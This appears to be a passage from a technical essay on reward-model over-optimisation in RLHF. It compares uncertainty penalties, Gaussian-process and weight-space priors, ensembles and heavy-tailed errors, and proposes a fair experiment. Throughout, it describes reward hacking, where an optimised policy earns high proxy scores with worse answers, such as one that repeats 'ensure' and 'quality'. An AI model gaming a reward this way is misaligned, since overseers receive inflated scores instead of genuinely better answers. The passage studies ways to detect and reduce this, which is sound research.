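A larger $k$ makes the penalised score more cautious. With a squared-exponential kernel, a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, an answer far from all the data has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its penalised score is $0 - k \times 1 = -k$. An answer with a known reward of 1 still scores 1, so the optimiser would lower its score by moving from that answer to one far from the data.

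The lengthscale determines what counts as far. The table shows the penalised score at $x = 3$ with $k = 1$, after one noise-free observation of a reward of 1 at $x = 0$.

| Lengthscale | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalised score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

The optimiser avoids $x = 3$ when the lengthscale is 1, but when it is 10, the optimiser treats $x = 3$ as nearly as good as the tested answer. The penalised score stays positive up to 0.83 lengthscales from the observation, so multiplying the lengthscale by ten makes the apparently safe region ten times as wide. The modeller would have to raise $k$ from 1 to about 12 to restore the region's original width. Wilson and colleagues found that fitted lengthscales tend to be too long, which is dangerous here because it makes the apparently safe region too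 wide.

A penalty does not remove the earlier problem with the prior mean. If every tested answer has a reward of about −2, an unfamiliar answer with a penalised score of −1 still ranks above all of them. A modeller can prevent this by setting the prior mean below the rewards of ordinary answers.

A simple prior on weights can fail in a different way. In the earlier straight-line example, where someone observes a reward of 2 at $x = 1$, the predicted reward rises by 0.67 for each unit of $x$, while its standard deviation eventually rises by 0.82. A penalty with $k = 1$ stops the optimiser at about $x = 1.7$, but if $k$ is below 0.82, the penalised score rises without limit. The squared-exponential kernel has no such threshold because its predictions return to the prior mean. This is an advantage, although some alternatives need less computation. Penalising the variance instead of the standard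 deviation also works for the straight line, because the variance grows with the square of $x$. Most language models also normalise their final features, which limits how high a linear reward can go.

If the prior is correct, the optimiser doesn't need a penalty to get the best average result. The *AISC team report*, written at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, explains why. Suppose 100 answers have true rewards drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a proxy score adds independent standard normal noise to each. The highest proxy score averages 3.5, but the true reward of that answer averages only 1.8, because choosing the highest score favours answers with positive noise. The posterior mean is half the proxy score, so it correctly predicts 1.8.

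In this example, the same answer is chosen either way. When some scores are less reliable than others, the correct posterior also changes the choice. In one of the report's simulations, the size of the errors varied between actions. The actions with the highest proxy scores had true values close to the prior mean, while actions with moderate scores had higher true values.

The report also concludes that the problem returns if the prior is wrong, because the optimiser then exploits the errors in the posterior mean. A penalty can therefore help protect against a wrong prior, but its size comes from that same prior, so it may be wrong too.

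### Experiments before 2025

Gao and colleagues' 2022 study of over-optimisation used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled comparisons for training smaller proxy models, then scored the answers that an optimiser found by maximising the proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score eventually fell. This design makes large experiments affordable, but it cannot detect any faults that a proxy inherits from the gold model.

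Researchers measure the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, where a policy is the system's probability of giving each possible answer. Picking the best of $n$ answers gives a divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This bound is 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.4 for 12,500.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles, scoring each answer by the ensemble's mean, its lowest score, or its mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues report in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) that the more pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without giving better answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

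Hahami and colleagues also show that the three rules are versions of one formula. For $K$ ensemble members with scores $r_i$, the cautious score is

$$-\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

This is the lowest value an adversary could achieve by shifting probability towards the low scores, counting the average score plus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original distribution. It approaches the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is very small. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

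For example, suppose eight members give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −1:

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a score far below that of any ensemble member. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also inaccurate, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members. The paper is purely theoretical. It also derives an optimistic formula, in which uncertainty raises the score, so probability theory alone does not give a modeller reason to be pessimistic.

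In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) tested a Laplace approximation over adapter weights. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and their proxy had 70 million. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They then picked the best of $n$ answers by reward, either unadjusted or minus a multiple of its standard deviation or variance.

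With the ordinary reward, the gold score began to fall at large $n$. Both penalties gave considerably better results, and the variance penalty did slightly better at low KL divergence. Yang and colleagues also give an example of severe over-optimisation during reinforcement learning, in which an answer kept repeating the words "ensure" and "quality". The proxy scored it 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9. However, they tested the penalties only on best-of-$n$ selection, where every candidate still comes from the original language model. Reinforcement learning can make a model frequently produce answers that the original model would almost never write.

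### Reinforcement learning tests since 2025

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. Their model, PURM, outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's reward, and they train both on ordinary comparisons. They score an answer's uncertainty from 0 to 1 by how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers, then subtract ten times this score from the mean.

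They used each reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter language model, whose answers then competed with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini judged the results.

| Reward model | Training steps before the peak | Peak win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single Bradley–Terry model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
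| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

The five-member ensembles delayed the decline by 40% but hardly changed the peak, and two of the three peaked lower than the single model. Sun and colleagues also found that the ensemble's uncertainty was about the same for ordinary chat as for unfamiliar data on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese, while PURM's was higher for the unfamiliar data. Without the penalty, PURM did about as well as a standard reward model, and with a penalty five times stronger, the language model failed to learn a stable strategy.

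PURM's result is the best in the table, but the explanation for it is doubtful. The penalty rises with overlap, and overlap falls as an answer's mean moves away from the others. If every standard deviation is 1, an answer overlaps completely with another that has the same mean, but only by 0.14 with one whose mean is 4 lower. A typical answer would then lose 10 points and an answer with a suspiciously high score only 1.4. Even with a standard deviation of 4, the high-scoring answer would lose only 5.4. A cautious penalty should take more points from the suspicious answer than from the typical one, so something other than caution about unfamiliar answers may have caused the improvement.

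Another problem with models like this is that comparisons alone cannot identify both the mean and the standard deviation in a Gaussian reward model, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged.

The scale of the rewards can change which answer ranks first, depending on the penalty for uncertainty. Suppose one answer has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If we subtract the variance from the mean, the first answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5. If we halve all four numbers, the model fits the comparisons equally well, but the second answer wins by 0.5 to 0.44. Rescaling never changes the ranking if we subtract the standard deviation instead.

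Fang and colleagues removed the ambiguity by labelling whether each answer exceeds two fixed levels of quality. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model against several reward models and scored it with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The plain Gaussian model did about as well as a Bradley–Terry model in best-of-$n$ selection but degraded quickly during reinforcement learning, while the version with quality labels remained stable. Best-of-$n$ results like Yang and colleagues' are therefore weak evidence of how a reward model will perform in reinforcement learning.

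The quality labels came from another reward model or from large language models, so this extra information could explain much of the improvement. The standard deviation here measures disagreement among judges, which is not epistemic uncertainty. Using lower quantiles of the reward distribution did improve best-of-$n$ selection, but this avoids divisive answers, not necessarily unfamiliar ones.

Banerjee and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and penalise departures from the original policy more heavily where the reward is uncertain. In their theory, the best policy multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\beta\sigma^2)$, where $r$ is the estimated reward, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\beta$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward of 2, the exponential is 7.4 if the variance is 1 but only 1.6 if the variance is 4.

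They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with the ordinary one for each of seven combinations of language model and reward model. With GPT-2 and a ten-member ensemble, the share of policies that ended up worse than the original fell from 29% to 5%. It fell by 5 to 29 percentage points in the other six combinations. Average quality did not change significantly in any of them, so the method reduced bad outcomes without improving answers overall.

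The GPT-2 result is the most informative because the error bars in the other six tests were correct by construction. In those tests, a language model gave each answer a range of scores, the training reward was a random draw from that range, and the true reward was its midpoint.

A different approach is to check error bars against held-out data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each answer an interval of plausible rewards and adjusted the intervals until they contained the intended share of held-out scores. They tested predictions for the half of the answers with the narrowest intervals. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, these predictions explained 54% of the variance in the scores, compared with 40% for an ensemble and 36% for a random half.

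In the abstract, Pan and colleagues also claim less reward hacking, but their reported experiments measure only prediction, and they leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work. They acknowledge that a severe shift in the answers during optimisation could make the intervals unreliable. This is a serious weakness, because the guarantee depends on new answers resembling the held-out ones, and optimisation tends to produce answers that differ from them.

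### Limiting how steeply a reward can change

A smooth reward could help even without error bars, because it has no room for a tall, narrow peak. A gradient penalty encourages this by adding the squared slope of the reward at sampled inputs to the training loss. A Lipschitz constraint is stricter and caps the slope everywhere at some number $L$:

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

If the true reward obeys this constraint and is known to be 1 at $x = 0$, it must be at least $1 - 3L$ at $x = 3$. This lower bound is −2 for $L = 1$ and 0.7 for $L = 0.1$, so the choice of $L$ matters as much as the choice of lengthscale did. The two settings are closely related, because under a squared-exponential prior with variance 1, the slope at any point has a standard deviation of $1/\ell$.

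A constraint that only the learned reward satisfies guarantees nothing about the true reward. It still limits how fast a false peak can rise, but it also prevents the model from learning real sharp changes in the true reward.

A test of gradient penalties would have to control for the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward halves every slope, but best-of-$n$ selection still picks the same answers. A study could therefore report a much smoother reward model that is no harder to exploit.

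None of the experiments above limited the slope. The nearest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty, which modestly improved the answers their reward model selected. But the penalty makes the reward smooth only across paraphrases, so its success supports that specific invariance more than smoothness in general.

### When one word changes everything

Human values can change sharply between similar texts. Suppose someone gives "Never take this pill with alcohol" a reward of 1, and the kernel places the version without "never" 0.1 lengthscales away. The model predicts a reward of 0.995 for the dangerous sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Subtracting one standard deviation as a penalty still leaves a score of 0.90. The penalty fails because the model's uncertainty is low even though its prediction is wrong.

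A shorter lengthscale would make the model less certain about the dangerous sentence, but also about harmless variations on every good answer. If the lengthscale is short enough, nearly all new answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The penalty then lowers their scores by the same amount, so it doesn't help the optimiser choose between them. This can also happen with an ordinary lengthscale in a high-dimensional space, where typical inputs are far apart.

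The best response is to use a representation that places the two sentences far apart. Engineers can also collect comparisons between sentences that differ by one important word. Both remedies are sensible, but they make the kernel's smoothness matter less and the features or data matter more.

### Errors that every model shares

A variance penalty lowers a score only to the extent that the reward models disagree. If five reward models all overrate an answer by 3 points and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a penalty of two standard deviations removes only 0.4 points. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles made this kind of shared error when they favoured formulaic answers.

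A Gaussian process partly addresses this problem. Its variance depends on where the data are, not on whether separate training runs agree, so the variance can be high for an answer that every member of an ensemble overrates, such as the long, useless answer in the earlier example.

This does not help with consistent mistakes in the judgements, which more comparisons only reinforce. It also does not help if the features don't distinguish unfamiliar answers from familiar ones. Similarly, FSP-Laplace needed realistic context points to detect unfamiliar images well.

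Engineers can reduce these problems by collecting new judgements on the answers the optimiser finds. A confident error then becomes training data, provided the judges recognise it. This would also help a weight-space model, so it is not a reason to prefer Gaussian processes.

### When extreme errors are common

Engineers usually add a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning to keep the new policy close to the original. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution.

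Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ for every $t$ above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. A policy that produces them in 1% of its answers raises its average reward by about 20, at a KL divergence of 0.08. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, the gain is still about 20 but the divergence falls to 0.00015. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 200.

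None of that gain is real, because the policy gives almost the same answers as before, apart from a few with extremely high scores. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily good answers. But Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice.

They give several reasons not to expect the worst. The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. The scores of the two reward models they examined, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, also looked mostly light-tailed. One plot of the larger model's scores on random text was ambiguous, but its scores on 16,000 texts from a chatbot were close to normal. When they searched for text that would get an extreme score from that model, the best example scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. A policy that used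 it 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. They warn that future reward models could still have heavy-tailed errors.

A bounded reward also prevents this failure, and a squared-exponential kernel provides one automatically. After a finite number of observations, the posterior mean is a weighted sum of bounded curves, so the predicted reward has a ceiling. Passing a network's output through an S-shaped function gives the same protection. Neither method makes the predicted reward accurate below the ceiling. If an unfamiliar answer is so harmful that its true reward is −1,000, the Gaussian process still predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

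Heavy tails can also make an uncertainty penalty ineffective. Among 12,500 answers with standard normal errors, the largest error is typically about 3.9. If the errors follow the $1/t^2$ rule, it is typically about 130, and a penalty of two or three points makes almost no difference. Hahami and colleagues suggest using a low quantile of the reward distribution, since extreme values affect it less. This helps only if the model represents the heavy tail, which an ordinary Gaussian process does not.

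### A fair test of the two priors

The reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ experiments above estimate uncertainty from network weights, ensembles or an extra output. Some uncertainty penalties helped, but none of these experiments compared a function-space prior with a weight-space prior on the same reward task. Cercola and colleagues came closer by comparing a Gaussian process with a Laplace approximation on the Rosenbrock function, but we can learn little about human preferences over text from a mathematical function.

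A fair test would train every reward model on the same comparisons and the same frozen language-model features. One model would have a linear reward with equal prior variance on each weight, and another would apply a squared-exponential kernel to the features. A third could use FSP-Laplace to give a network that kernel as its prior. All the models would need the same average prior variance for the difference in reward between two answers. Otherwise, one prior might perform better only because it made larger rewards more plausible.

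The researchers should tune the penalty's $k$ separately for each model on one set of prompts and test it on another. They should also try lengthscales several times shorter and longer than the fitted one, because a method that works only at the right lengthscale would be hard to trust.

Researchers should then optimise against each reward model using both best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning, at several levels of KL divergence. People should judge the final answers, since a gold model may share the proxy's mistakes. The test prompts should include sentences where one word reverses the meaning, and cases where all the original comparisons favoured a fault such as unnecessary length.

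Measuring average quality is not enough, because Banerjee and colleagues' method reduced the number of failures without changing the average. Comparing failure rates takes many training runs. If the true rates were 29% and 5%, ten runs per method would produce about three failures for one method and one or none for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If the kernel's advantage grew with stronger optimisation and persisted under reasonable changes in lengthscale, that would be good evidence for function-space priors. If the linear model did just as well once the researchers had matched the prior variance and tuned the penalty, the protection would come from the features and the penalty, and the kernel would add little.
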